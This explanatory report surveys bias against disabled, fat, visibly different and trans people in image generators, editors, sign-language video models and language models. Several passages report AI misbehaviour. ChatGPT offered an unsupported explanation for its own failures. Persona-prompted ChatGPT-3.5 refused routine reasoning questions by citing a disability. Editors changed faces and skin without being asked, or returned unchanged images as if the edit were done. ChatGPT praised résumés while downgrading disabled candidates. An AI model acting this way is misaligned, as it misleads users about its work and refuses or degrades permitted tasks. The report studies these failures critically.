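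It is hard to say how many conditions ordinary image generators omit, partly because auditors tend to leave out the ones most likely to be missing. INCLUDE-BENCH omits cognitive and intellectual disabilities, and Tian and colleagues excluded chronic illness from their comparison of disability categories because it has no clear visual cues.

### Jess Smith's left arm

Jess Smith is a former Australian Paralympic swimmer whose left arm ends below the elbow. In the summer of 2025 she wanted a more glamorous headshot, so she uploaded a full-length photograph of herself to ChatGPT and specified that she was missing part of that arm. The BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, published that October, reports that no matter how she changed the prompt, ChatGPT produced either a woman with two arms or a woman with a metal device in place of the missing part.

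When ChatGPT drew a woman with two arms, it ignored Smith's request, even though it had a photograph to work from. It also wrongly drew a metal arm, though Smith had not asked for a prosthesis. This second error fits what the disability scholar Ashley Shew calls technoableism, which Tian and colleagues summarise as a belief in technology that treats correcting or eliminating disability as desirable in itself.

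When she asked ChatGPT why it kept failing, it answered that it didn't have enough data. This may be true, but the answer is poor evidence for it, because a language model can write a plausible explanation without access to an image generator's training records.

In early October, after the BBC had asked about the problem, Smith tried again and got an accurate picture of a woman with one arm. OpenAI told the BBC that it had recently "made meaningful improvements" to its image model and was still refining its post-training methods and adding more diverse examples to reduce bias. OpenAI didn't specify in the statement which change led to the accurate image, or whether the BBC's question played a part.

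The model had probably improved, given Smith's success after repeated failures and OpenAI's statement. This evidence doesn't show how often it now succeeds, or whether it draws a missing leg equally well. After Smith posted about the problem on LinkedIn, a man told her that his own AI app could make the picture, but it failed in the same way as ChatGPT.

Smith does not see herself as disabled. As an example of a barrier, she describes a tap in a public toilet that the user has to hold down, and she blames the designer for not thinking of her. Her case also shows that a generator can erase the non-normative body of someone who doesn't call herself disabled.

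### Why dwarfism and blindness go wrong differently

Microsoft has compared disabilities more systematically but has published very little about the result. In a footnote, Thieme and colleagues describe an internal review of pictures from an off-the-shelf image generation service. The reviewers used 662 prompts covering ten main types of disability. Of these, 612 were benign and 50 were adversarial, meaning written to provoke bad output. Two disability experts judged the pictures by hand and found higher defect rates for dwarfism and for blindness and low vision than for other groups.

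The footnote gives no rates and doesn't define a defect or name the service. Its list of types includes mobility, speech and mental health but not dwarfism, which the reviewers presumably counted under another heading. With an average of only 66 prompts per type, a moderate difference between two types could be due to chance. Microsoft still used the result to choose its partners, which were organisations of people with dwarfism and people with vision impairments. The review is reasonable grounds for studying these two groups more closely, but not for ranking all ten.

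Thieme and colleagues point out that the two groups pose different problems for a generator. The visual characteristics of dwarfism are inseparable from the person, so the generator has to draw the whole body in the right proportions and at the right scale relative to the chairs, doors and people around it. Adding an object can't make up for a mistake. A figure drawn with average proportions no longer shows dwarfism, and an adult who is merely drawn smaller may look like a child. Thieme's team removed such infantilising pictures before asking the partner organisations to rate a set.

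To show that a person is blind, an image generator can usually add a cane and doesn't need to change the body. Most viewers would not know that the person is blind without the cane. It has to be the right type, held correctly, and touching the ground in a sensible place. Wrongly drawn devices were among the complaints in Mack's 2024 focus groups.

The difference also affects how much control people have over disclosing a disability. A blind woman can fold up her cane for a portrait, but a woman with dwarfism can't hide her proportions. Thieme and colleagues cite research on avatars in which people wanted to decide how and when to reveal a disability, and some preferred to play it down around certain people. An image of a blind person without a cane could therefore erase their disability or show them as they wanted to be shown.

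### How many pictures of "a person" should show a disability?

About 16% of people are disabled, but many disabilities aren't visible, so a representative set of pictures of "a person" would show a disability in fewer than 16 of every 100. If, for illustration, a quarter of disabled people had a disability that shows in a full-length photograph, the expected share would be 4%. It would be lower for headshots, which cut off wheelchairs and prosthetic legs.

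A generator that made 16% of its people recognisably disabled would overshoot this figure fourfold, probably by showing them in wheelchairs, which would replace omission with a stereotype. The better target is the share of people whose disability would be visible in the kind of picture requested. Nobody knows this share precisely, but it is well above zero.

A low target is also hard to test. If the right share is *s*, the chance that *n* independent pictures contain no visible disability at all is

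$$P(\text{none}) = (1 - s)^n$$

With *s* at 4%, a representative generator would show no visible disability in a set of 20 pictures 44% of the time. An auditor would need 74 such pictures in a row for the probability of that result to fall below the usual 5% threshold. A few pictures of "a person" with no visible disability are therefore almost no evidence that a generator underrepresents disabled people.

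Chronic pain is a harder case because someone who has lived with it for years may look entirely comfortable in a photograph. Tian and colleagues note that pictures of such conditions rely on atmosphere or setting, since the person has no distinct physical marker. A single portrait therefore can't leave out chronic pain itself, but it can leave out a detail the user requested, such as a heat pad or a stool at the kitchen counter.

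If every picture for "a person with chronic pain" shows someone clutching their back in a dim bedroom, the set leaves out people who have pain while they teach a class or cook dinner. Adding more visible suffering would make this worse. It would be better to vary the scenes and accept that some of the pictures will look like pictures of anybody, perhaps with a caption saying that the person has chronic pain.

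### Photographs altered by editing tools

When a tool edits a photograph of a real person, its output can be compared with the original. Many current tools regenerate the whole picture using the original as a guide, so a request to change one part can alter another. Naomi Bowman, who has sight in only one eye, asked ChatGPT to blur the background of a photograph. She told the BBC that it "changed my face completely and evened out my eyes", even when she explained that she had an eye condition and asked it to leave her face alone.

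In a similar case a year later, Rhiannon Morgan, a Welsh woman with a rare skin condition, found that a picture of her in a workplace newsletter showed smoothed skin, without the redness and hard skin on her hands. According to Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026), someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the images. The design company Canva said it does not automatically retouch photos and was investigating, so the cause remains unknown.

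Sometimes the user wants the disability or difference removed. In July 2026, PinkNews' *Katie Piper calls out Grok AI* (2026) reported that people had asked Grok to make Piper, a British broadcaster who survived an acid attack, "look normal". BBC Wales later gave five tools photographs of people with visible differences and the instruction "make this person normal". Tech Times UK reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences in the first test, while Claude and Meta AI refused. Gemini refused to edit a second photograph, but ChatGPT and Grok complied again. The instruction never mentioned a scar or a birthmark, so the tools that complied had to infer what wasn't normal. This problem differs from Bowman's because the user had asked for a change of this kind. A handful of photographs also can't establish how any of the tools usually behaves.

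Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, measured unrequested changes on a larger scale. They applied 20 instructions to 84 portraits with three open-weight editors, producing 5,040 edits. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, but software judged that 62–71% of the results had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The figure was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people. Human raters saw the same racial pattern, but the average lightening they reported was only about a third as large. Unrequested changes to a person's identity are evidently a general fault of these editors and don't affect only disabled people.

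The study can't show how often editors remove a disability. Its source portraits are all frontal views with an upright head, a requirement that would exclude some disabled people. They are also close-ups of faces, so they couldn't reveal a "restored" arm. Smith's two-armed pictures remain the clearest reported example of such a change.

Seo and colleagues also looked for the opposite failure, in which an editor returns a plausible picture but hardly makes the requested change. They call this soft erasure and define it as a score of 2 or less out of 5 for edit success. In one example, an editor was told to portray someone as a wheelchair user injured in a civil conflict and returned the portrait unchanged. But the instruction also asked for a depiction "centered on the face", where a wheelchair might not be visible anyway. Scoring software may miss some of these failures. On a shared sample,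 it gave the weakest editor, Step1X-Edit, an average of 3.90 for edit success, while human raters gave it 2.97.

Seo and colleagues tried to prevent unwanted changes by adding a description of the person's skin, eyes, hair and other distinctive features to the instruction. With the FLUX.2-dev editor, this lowered the race-change score of Black people's portraits by 1.48 points on a five-point scale, but edit success also fell. Bowman had tried a similar approach with ChatGPT, and it didn't work. As Seo and colleagues argue, such workarounds burden the people whose pictures are most likely to go wrong.

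### Video and sign language

There is less evidence about general video models, and it is older. WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reviewed hundreds of Sora videos and found that the disabled people in them were wheelchair users. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora, so this finding is mostly of historical interest.

Video matters especially for sign languages, which use movement as well as handshape and position. They also use the face and body for grammar, so a signer with perfect hands but a blank face may leave out part of the sentence. In December 2024, Rylo prompted still-image generators to show an interpreter making the American Sign Language sign for "house". DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 both produced the wrong handshapes in the wrong positions, and Imagen 3 refused the request.

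Specialised systems do better, but their signing still falls well short of human signing. *Towards AI-Driven Sign Language Generation with Non-Manual Markers*, from Apple, lists poor grammar, missing facial cues and unconvincing movement as common faults. In *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling* (2025), five native British Sign Language interpreters rated generated videos, giving the best method an average of 5.47 out of 10 for accuracy and 4.07 for realism. In *LLM Is a Good Conditioner* (2026), ten raters scored a new method at least three points out of ten above an older one, but still scored videos of real signers highest.

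These ratings depend heavily on whether the raters have seen the text and whether they sign. The raters for *LLM Is a Good Conditioner* saw each generated video alongside the real one and judged how well it matched the text, which is easier than understanding the video without the text. *SignFLIP* (2026) used a stricter test, in which participants first watched a video without the text and wrote down what they thought it meant. *Diverse Signer Avatars* found that the videos non-signers liked best were not the most accurate. A hearing manager who doesn't sign could therefore approve an attractive, fluent-looking avatar for a public announcement even though Deaf viewers can't understand its signing.

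## Body size, facial difference and gender-variant bodies in generated images

Like Jess Smith, many people whose bodies fall outside the norm don't see themselves as disabled. Scholars and advocates from these groups describe their experience in terms other than disability, which affects what an auditor should count as a fault.

Fat studies is an academic field that treats body size as a social and political matter and rejects the medical framing of it. Its scholars use "fat" as a plain description, like "tall", and object to "overweight" and "obese" because those words turn a size into a diagnosis. *Decoding Fatphobia* (Warren, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) follows this usage and criticises the body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, for its origins in data on white men. Quetelet, who introduced the idea of the average man, also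 devised the BMI formula, which doctors now use to define a normal weight.

Trans people do not generally regard being trans as a disability or an illness, and in 2019 the World Health Organization moved the relevant diagnosis out of its chapter on mental disorders. The British charity Changing Faces uses "visible difference" for scars, marks and conditions that affect someone's appearance. Much of its campaigning concerns other people's reactions, including filmmakers' habit of giving villains scars.

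### Body size when the prompt doesn't mention it

Researchers at the University of Toronto had Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion make 300 pictures of female and male bodies, female and male athletes, and athletes of unspecified sex. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, 120 of the pictures came from prompts as plain as "a full-body portrait photo image of a female". More than 90% of those showed shiny hair, clear skin and a symmetrical face. None showed a woman over 40, a bald man or anyone with a visible disability.

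The absence of visible disabilities is significant because full-length portraits can show disabilities that headshots would cut off. If 4% of people had a disability visible in such a portrait, as the previous section assumed for illustration, a representative generator would produce 120 portraits with no visible disabilities less than 1% of the time.

The athletes were even more uniform. *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia* (Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish, 2026) reports that 98.4% were lean, 93.4% were muscular and all wore revealing clothes. Sprinters may have such bodies, but shot-putters and sumo wrestlers don't. When the prompt specified only "athlete", 90% of the images showed men. An earlier version of the study with 48 images, *The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, found that 95.6% of the non-athletes also had low body fat. The athletes differed in muscularity,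 with 91.7% highly muscular, compared with 37.5% of the non-athletes.

In Axios's *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), mental health experts say that AI-generated influencers are making unattainable bodies more common on screens. In the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025), the researchers call for more work on effects on viewers, such as changes in self-esteem, which their count of pictures could not measure.

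### Which character traits get a fat body

Warren and colleagues studied size indirectly, using moral terms that fat studies scholars associate with stereotypes about weight, such as "lazy" and "gluttonous". They paired each term with an opposite and had DALL·E 3 generate 100 images for each of the 40 words, using the prompt "photo of a person who is [characteristic]". Four raters scored every person on a scale of drawn bodies from 1 (extremely thin) to 10 (extremely fat), and the researchers averaged their scores.

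Only 3.4% of the generated people looked fat, while 73% of American adults are overweight or obese by BMI. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a clothed person with a BMI of 26 counts as overweight but may look average to a rater. The gap for obesity is harder to explain this way, since 2.1% of the generated people looked obese, compared with 42% of American adults who are. Among the generated people, 24% looked underweight, compared with 1.6% of American adults who are.

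None of the 20 positive words produced a fat person, and "charitable" and "pure" mostly produced people whom the raters considered underweight. Among the negative words, "gluttonous" produced the highest share of fat people, with 42% rated obese. The next highest were "immoderate" (23% rated overweight or obese), "lazy" (18%), "unhealthy" (14%) and "greedy" (12%).

Warren and colleagues conclude that DALL·E 3 associates fatness with bad character, but their results suggest a narrower association. The model produced no fat people for "sinful", "immoral", "bad" or "unintelligent", and the average weights for negative and positive words differed by only about half a point out of ten. Fat people appeared mainly for words about appetite, idleness and ill health, and "gluttonous" alone accounted for roughly a third of them. A stereotype that fat people eat too much and move too little would produce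 this pattern without any general link between weight and bad character.

Models that describe images can also associate fatness with laziness. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, gave such models generated pictures of people, and the models' words for fat people included "lazy", "sedentary" and "unhealthy". The association could grow stronger if developers train these models on pictures from generators that illustrate laziness with fat people, or train the generators on these models' descriptions.

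Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, collected 9,060 pictures of people with 29 diseases from Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney. Raters judged 3–5% of the patients overweight, depending on the generator, although 32% of the general population is overweight. One of the 29 diseases was obesity, which would account for about 3.4% of the pictures. If the generators drew those patients as fat, almost none of the patients with the other 28 diseases were. Wiegand and colleagues advise caution about the weight ratings, because the pictures did not show whole bodies and weight is hard to judge from a face.

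### Asking for a fat person

A model may not generate the body a user asks for. For a March 2025 investigation of OpenAI's video generator Sora, WIRED made ten videos from each of 25 prompts. Open-ended prompts produced slim or athletic people with no visible disability. For "A fat person running", seven of the ten videos showed people who were clearly not fat. With only ten videos, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but even 35% would be a serious fault for such a simple prompt.

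Amy Gaeta, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called this an "indirect refusal". She suggested that the training data may contain few fat runners, or that content moderation may have interfered. For the prompt "A disabled person", all ten videos showed someone in a wheelchair, and none of the wheelchairs moved. The titles Sora gave the videos often called the person "inspiring" or "empowering", although the person was only sitting there. Stella Young's objection applies more to these titles than to the footage.

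Sora 2 could generate videos of fat people. Futurism's *Funny Farm* describes many Sora 2 videos that mock them, with fat Olympics, fat trampoline jumps and a ranking of "Sora AI fat videos" that had 233,000 views on YouTube. Users wrote those prompts, so the videos are little evidence of what the model generates by default. But they make a purely technical explanation for missing fat people less convincing for newer models.

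Stigmatising images of fat people predate generative AI. *Obesity stigma in online news* examined 549 images that accompanied stories about obesity on five American news sites in 2009, and classed 72% of those showing an overweight or obese person as stigmatising. The photographs were significantly more likely to crop out the heads of fat people than of thin people. Mack's focus groups complained about the same cropping in generated pictures of wheelchair users. *Visual Representations in AI* (Vargas-Veleda, Rodríguez-González and Marauri-Castillo, 2025) reports that DALL·E and Flux 1 rarely placed non-normative bodies in positive contexts.

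### Faces, scars and surgery

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether image models tend to leave out unflattering features when prompted to draw them. They used GPT-4 to generate positive, negative and neutral adjectives for parts of the body, and built 1,496 prompts from them, such as "a man with a hooked nose". They then used two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, to make 5,984 images. Sixty women and non-binary people who use social media every day rated 1,200 of the images.

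The overall counts resemble Toronto's. The raters judged 74% of the people to be between 18 and 34, and assigned 86.5% to the three lightest of six skin tones. They rated about 22% of the pictures as at least somewhat sexualised, though F-Lite's developers say they trained it only on safe-for-work images.

The evidence of erasure is weaker. Raters scored each picture from 1 to 6 on how well it matched its prompt, and pictures of negative features did not score significantly lower than pictures of positive or neutral ones. In the examples Dinkar and colleagues selected as illustrations, the women "with narrow lips" arguably had full ones. None of the men "with a hooked nose" had a hooked nose, and one had horns. These examples can't show how common such failures are, and they concern ordinary features. A model that draws narrow lips inaccurately may do worse with a cleft lip or a burn scar,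 but that is a guess.

Dinkar and colleagues also compared smaller groups of pictures. They report that negative prompts led to more sexualised pictures, and that non-binary people looked younger than women when the prompt was negative. These results may be reversed, because the statistical routine they name subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but they interpret the differences the other way round. If they printed its output unchanged, all of these comparisons are backwards. One odd result suggests that they did. On their reading, women described in flattering terms looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women described neutrally. Reversing the signs would make that result sensible, and would also mean that women with negative features matched their prompts worst, as the erasure hypothesis predicted. The percentages for age, skin tone and sexualised content do not depend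 on the direction of subtraction.

Dinkar and colleagues' most direct evidence about facial difference comes from instructions for users. Freepik, the company behind F-Lite, suggests improving picture quality with a long negative prompt that includes "extra limbs, missing limbs, disfigured face", "deformed" and "distorted proportions". The prompt is meant to prevent anatomical errors, such as a person with four legs. But guidance moves every picture away from whatever the negative prompt describes, and the list doesn't distinguish a badly generated arm from Jess Smith's. A user who includes it and asks for an amputee gives the model contradictory instructions. The size of this effect is unknown because Dinkar and colleagues did not use negative prompts for their own pictures.

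Cancer treatment often leaves scars, and many people have a breast removed. In *Visualizing cancer and survivorship with generative AI?*, Varela-Rodríguez and Plage (2025) examined 262 pictures that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion made for prompts about breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer. Only four showed scars, and none showed the tattoos that some women get over mastectomy scars. The low count alone does not prove that the models tend to leave out scars, because clothes would hide most such scars in real photographs too, and nudity filters make pictures of bare chests less likely.

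Instead, the models used pink in 44% of the pictures and a ribbon in 31%. In three Stable Diffusion pictures the ribbon grew out of the person's skin, and in another it covered the face. The word used for the person also made a large difference. Almost all the "patient" pictures (98.2%) showed signs of treatment, such as hair loss or a drip, compared with 51.8% of the "survivor" pictures, which tended to be cheerful. These models are now old, but the contrast between a sad patient and a smiling survivor closely resembles the one between pity and inspiration in pictures of disabled people.

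### Trans and non-binary people

The main study of gender-variant people in generated images, *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023), also tested older models, namely DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its prompts combined ten everyday or commercial templates with terms such as "transgender", "non-binary" and "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender identity. Six annotators labelled 984 of the images.

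Nudity appeared in 12% of the pictures for trans terms and 14% of those for two-spirit terms, both significantly more than for prompts with just "man", "woman" or "person". The trans figure probably understates how often the models generated nudity, because Stable Diffusion replaced some pictures with black squares when its filter detected nudity, most often for "transgender".

Other faults made the people look less real. About 28% of the pictures for non-binary terms contained text or symbols, and 18% of those for "queer" contained a flag. The models often rendered "two-spirit" literally, as two people, typically in an approximation of traditional dress. Trans women often had features that viewers would consider masculine. Ungless and colleagues see nothing wrong with a picture of a woman with a beard, but they consider it a stereotype when every trans woman in a set looks like that.

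They also surveyed 35 people whose gender differed from the one assigned to them at birth, and interviewed four. Respondents strongly disliked the idea of avoiding offensive pictures by making a model ignore words like "trans" and draw a generic person, which would erase the people those words describe. They preferred adding more training images, though some worried about the safety of a labelled collection of trans people. All the respondents knew something about AI, 30 were white, and none of the interviewees was a trans woman, although some of the worst pictures were of trans women.

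Later researchers have often left these groups out. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most work on gender bias did not consider non-binary people. Some audits also overlook these groups when judging whether images are accurate. Wiegand and colleagues classed pictures of women with prostate cancer as plainly wrong. Trans women can have prostate cancer, so an occasional picture like this would be accurate, although that is unlikely to be why the generators produced them.

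### Whether one explanation fits

Fat people are nearly as absent from images generated with neutral prompts as visibly disabled people and trans people are, although most American adults are fat by BMI. Visibly disabled people and trans people are small minorities, so a generator that slightly favoured common body types might easily leave them out. Rarity cannot explain the absence of fat people, so whatever excludes them must favour certain bodies for another reason.

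Prompts that name disability produce a wheelchair almost every time, those that name cancer often produce a ribbon, and those that name queer identities sometimes produce a flag. A model can add these objects to an otherwise standard body. Fatness, like dwarfism or a missing forearm, requires a different body, and Sora mostly failed to draw one. But DALL·E 3 readily drew obese people for "gluttonous", so at least one model could change the body when the context matched a stereotype.

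The contexts in which people use each word may explain much of this. Few people caption a holiday photograph "fat woman on a beach" or "transgender man at a barbecue". They write "fat" or "obese" when the topic is weight, and "patient" when it is treatment. Ungless and colleagues point out that pornography often uses "transgender" as a label. A model trained on such captions would sexualise trans people, medicalise patients and show fat people overeating, all for the same reason. This would also explain why audits of disability have mostly found images of pity, heroism and hospitals, although few of them looked for nudity.

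This account works only for prompts that name the group. The same holiday photographs, captioned "woman on a beach", should teach a model that women on beaches come in many sizes, yet prompts that don't mention size produce thin women. More and better captions might therefore correct the images for "a fat runner" without changing the thin runners produced for "a runner".

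## How language models describe disabled people

A language model can say that someone has dyslexia or depression without a visual cue such as a wheelchair or a dark room, so the difficulty of showing a disability in a picture can't explain stereotypes in text. But a story or profile has to describe the person's life, and a model can rely on stock ideas about disability when it does.

### Five kinds of misrepresentation

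Take an imaginary blind accountant called Daniel.

- Pity presents his life as a misfortune: "Trapped in darkness, Daniel longs for everything that other people take for granted."
- Inspiration turns him into a lesson for others: "If Daniel can get to the office every morning, what's stopping you?"
- Incapacity assumes that he can't do things: "Daniel is blind, so a colleague will have to check his figures."
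- Omission leaves him out: "To make the office accessible to everyone, install a ramp and wider doors."
- Idealisation takes the difficulty out of his life: "Losing his sight was a gift that taught Daniel what really matters."

Inspiration and idealisation often appear together, but an inspirational text can dwell on hardship, while an idealised one omits it or mentions it only as already overcome. *ABLEIST* (2025) makes finer distinctions, using eight categories for hiring scenarios written by language models, including infantilisation, tokenism and "superhumanization".

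Some of these sentences could be true of a real person. An accountant's colleagues, for example, may check his figures because they check everybody's. As with pictures of wheelchairs, the problem is often clear only when the same idea appears in many texts.

### Early tests

*A Study of Implicit Bias in Pretrained Language Models against People with Disabilities* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2022) uses perturbation sensitivity analysis, in which researchers swap one word in a sentence (for example, changing "my neighbour is a tall person" to "my neighbour is a deaf person") and check whether the sentence's score changes. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) summarises this and similar work as showing that models such as BERT and GPT-2 gave more negative or toxic scores to sentences containing words related to disability.

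BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are far weaker than today's chatbots. The test also measures an association with a word, which is quite different from what a model would write if asked about a deaf neighbour.

In *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues studied whole answers by having disabled people converse with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, and discuss its replies in focus groups. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that participants found the outputs subtly offensive and reductive. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) adds that the answers were sometimes helpful but frequently contained misunderstandings and stereotypes. Software that detects insults would miss most of these problems. LaMDA is long out of use, so the focus groups are better evidence of what disabled readers object to than of how current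 models write.

### Models told to play a disabled person

Developers often give a language model a persona, such as a patient tutor or a character in a game. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested whether a persona affects how well a model reasons. They tested ChatGPT-3.5 with 19 personas, including "a physically-disabled person" and "an able-bodied person", on questions from 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. Each score is an average of nine runs, three for each of three wordings of the persona instruction.

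The physically disabled persona scored 33% lower than the able-bodied one on average, a relative drop like that from 60% correct to 40%. The difference was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. On high school world history, the disabled persona's accuracy was 64% lower than that of a persona described only as "a human".

Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors. One began, "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to perform mathematical calculations". Yet ChatGPT-3.5 rejected the idea that disabled people are worse at mathematics when Gupta and colleagues asked it directly. On questions that both personas answered, the gap was smaller but remained.

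The instructions can't explain the gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas, because both had the same ones. One of them told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which implies that the persona should affect the answers. The wording did affect the size of the gap, and with one of the three instructions, the average drop for the disabled persona rose from 40% to 53%.

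Telling ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse or not to stereotype made little difference, but giving the persona a profession that matched the subject, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the gap considerably. One interpretation is that when the prompt said only that a person was disabled, the model treated that description as complete and answered as if the person had learned nothing at school.

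#### Whether newer models still do this

Gupta and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on three other models, with one instruction and one run. A later release of ChatGPT-3.5, from November 2023, was more biased than the June version used in the main experiment. Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo had much smaller gaps between the disabled and able-bodied personas, although GPT-4-Turbo's disabled persona still scored significantly below its "human" one. The 33% figure therefore applies to one model from mid-2023 and was already too high for the best model available that November.

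Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) retested parts of the experiment in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They gave 15 of the same kinds of persona, including disabled and able-bodied people, to 16 open models and counted refusals. On a logic task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), the larger Llama 2 model refused 12.56% of the time, while a Llama 3.2 model never refused. Refusals were more common when the models had to rate how polite or offensive a text was. In those ratings, the able-bodied persona had the lowest average refusal rate of any persona, 4.24%. The disabled persona was in neither the top five nor the bottom five, so its rate must be between about 5.6% and 8.3%. These averages include the old models, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas affect refusals less as models become more capable.

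They didn't measure whether the answers were correct. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) did measure performance, on tasks such as shopping online and playing a card game, and found that giving a model a persona could lower its score by as much as 26 percentage points. None of the 23 personas was disabled. Some of the results also look more like instability than prejudice. For example, telling one model that it was white lowered its card-game score by 24 points, which no familiar stereotype would predict. Refusals that cite a disability are easier to interpret, and they appear to have become rare. It is still unclear whether current models reason worse in the role of a disabled person.

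### Posts by models and posts by disabled people

Bombieri and colleagues compared posts that models write in the voice of disabled people with posts that disabled people write themselves. They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, all of which newer models have since replaced. Each prompt followed the pattern "Imagine you are [person]. Write a post on social media introducing yourself and [activity]". The person had either an unspecified disability or one of five specific conditions: autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. The six activities included describing the day's emotions, asking the community a question and sharing experiences of the disability. The researchers ran each combination ten times, which gave 360 posts per model, and generated another 360 per model from prompts that said only "a person".

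The human posts came from six Reddit forums, one for disability in general and one for each of the five conditions. Mixtral filtered out posts by relatives, doctors and others, and three annotators checked a sample of what remained. This left about 1,250 posts by people who said they were disabled.

| | Positive overall | Signs of moderate depression | Signs of severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|
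| Reddit users | about 47% | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.4% | 4.2% | 0% |

Software produced all of these figures. The program VADER rated sentiment by looking up words in a list, and a model trained on social media posts checked for signs of depression. Mixtral's posts were also overwhelmingly positive, and only one showed signs of depression. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no signs of it, even when the prompt specified a person with depression.

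The 204 Reddit posts from the depression forum could have skewed the comparison, but even if the software flagged all of them, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the posts from the other five forums. Including the depression posts was fair in any case, since one in six of the models' prompts also specified depression.

#### The words that differ

Bombieri and colleagues then looked for words that distinguish the two sets of posts. For each word, the method compares the log-odds of its appearing in one set with the log-odds for the other, and divides the difference by its uncertainty:

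$$z_w = \frac{\hat{\delta}_w}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(\hat{\delta}_w)}}$$

Here δ is the difference in log-odds for the word *w*. They counted a word as distinctive if *z* exceeded 1.96, and kept only words that a standard lexicon links to an emotion. With so many words to test, some will pass that threshold by chance, but the top of each list is far above it:

| Models used more often | *z* | Reddit users used more often | *z* |
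|---|---|---|---|
| share | 19.1 | job | 10.2 |
| community | 17.1 | pain | 9.1 |
| unique | 11.0 | school | 8.8 |
| inclusion | 10.7 | doctor | 6.9 |
| journey | 10.4 | money | 6.0 |

The models' posts also tended to follow one plot, which Bombieri and colleagues call challenge, growth and acceptance. A post Gemini wrote as an autistic person describes being overwhelmed by loud noises and then states, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". Many Reddit posts never reach growth or acceptance. One autistic user describes being constantly close to a meltdown, and the excerpt ends with the user irritated by the entire world.

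#### How much the comparison proves

Reddit posts are not a neutral record of disabled people's lives, because people often post when something has gone wrong and have less reason to write about a job that is going well. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums are not described as places for complaints, but the researchers' own list of words that Reddit users favour includes both "advice" and "vent". The prompts also asked the models for introductions, a cheerful kind of writing, while many of the Reddit posts are nothing like introductions. The size of the gap between the models' text and the Reddit posts therefore doesn't measure how far the models are from the truth.

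The models' posts about "a person" were almost entirely positive too. In GPT-4o-mini's posts, for example, the person drinks espresso, hikes through breathtaking scenery and eats avocado toast with friends. This weakens the claim that models overcorrect for prejudice against disabled people, since a model that writes positively about everyone will also write positively about disabled people. Testing for overcorrection would require Reddit posts by non-disabled people, which Bombieri and colleagues did not collect because people seldom mention that they are non-disabled.

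The differences between the models' two sets of posts are better evidence of a specific idea of disability. Posts by "a person" used more words about work and pleasure, such as "career", "productivity", "dinner" and "festival", while posts by disabled personas used more words like "inclusive", "struggle", "proud" and "victory". The plot of challenge, growth and acceptance in the disabled personas' posts was largely missing from posts by "a person", which mostly described the person's day.

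Bombieri and colleagues also report that the words distinctive of disabled personas were more negative (39% against 21%), and they infer that the models associate disability with negative emotion even though the posts sound cheerful. The method may explain part of this difference, because the lexicon links the words "disability", "blindness" and "palsy" to emotions, presumably unpleasant ones. A post can therefore score as more negative just because it names its author's condition.

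Bombieri and colleagues describe earlier work in which Bombieri and Rospocher had models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 fill in survey questionnaires as disabled people. In that role, the models reported less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. Disabled people do have lower incomes on average, so some of those answers may be realistic. The models evidently have information about hardship but seldom include it in the social media posts. The type of text requested may affect their descriptions as much as what they have learned about disability.

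### Whether a cheerful portrayal does harm

One objection to praising people as strong is that the praise can replace attention to whatever made their strength necessary. Bombieri and colleagues cite research showing that language models often describe Black women as strong and resilient. Those words have historically been offered as the answer to poverty and inequality, as though people who can bear a bad situation don't need anyone to change it. Similarly, a post about a disabled person who triumphs through determination leaves out barriers such as an employer's refusal to adapt a desk.

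Idealised text can also make people who are struggling feel like failures. If every published account of blindness ends in acceptance, a newly blind person who is angry and short of money may think they are at fault. Bombieri and colleagues call this toxic positivity. The effect is plausible, but their study does not demonstrate it because they did not test how disabled readers respond to the posts.

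Language models can also praise disabled people while treating them worse. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT evaluated pairs of résumés that were identical except for disability-related content. ChatGPT often added overly positive statements about the résumé that mentioned disability, while subtly playing down the candidate's experience. An employer who measured only the tone of the evaluations would have missed this.

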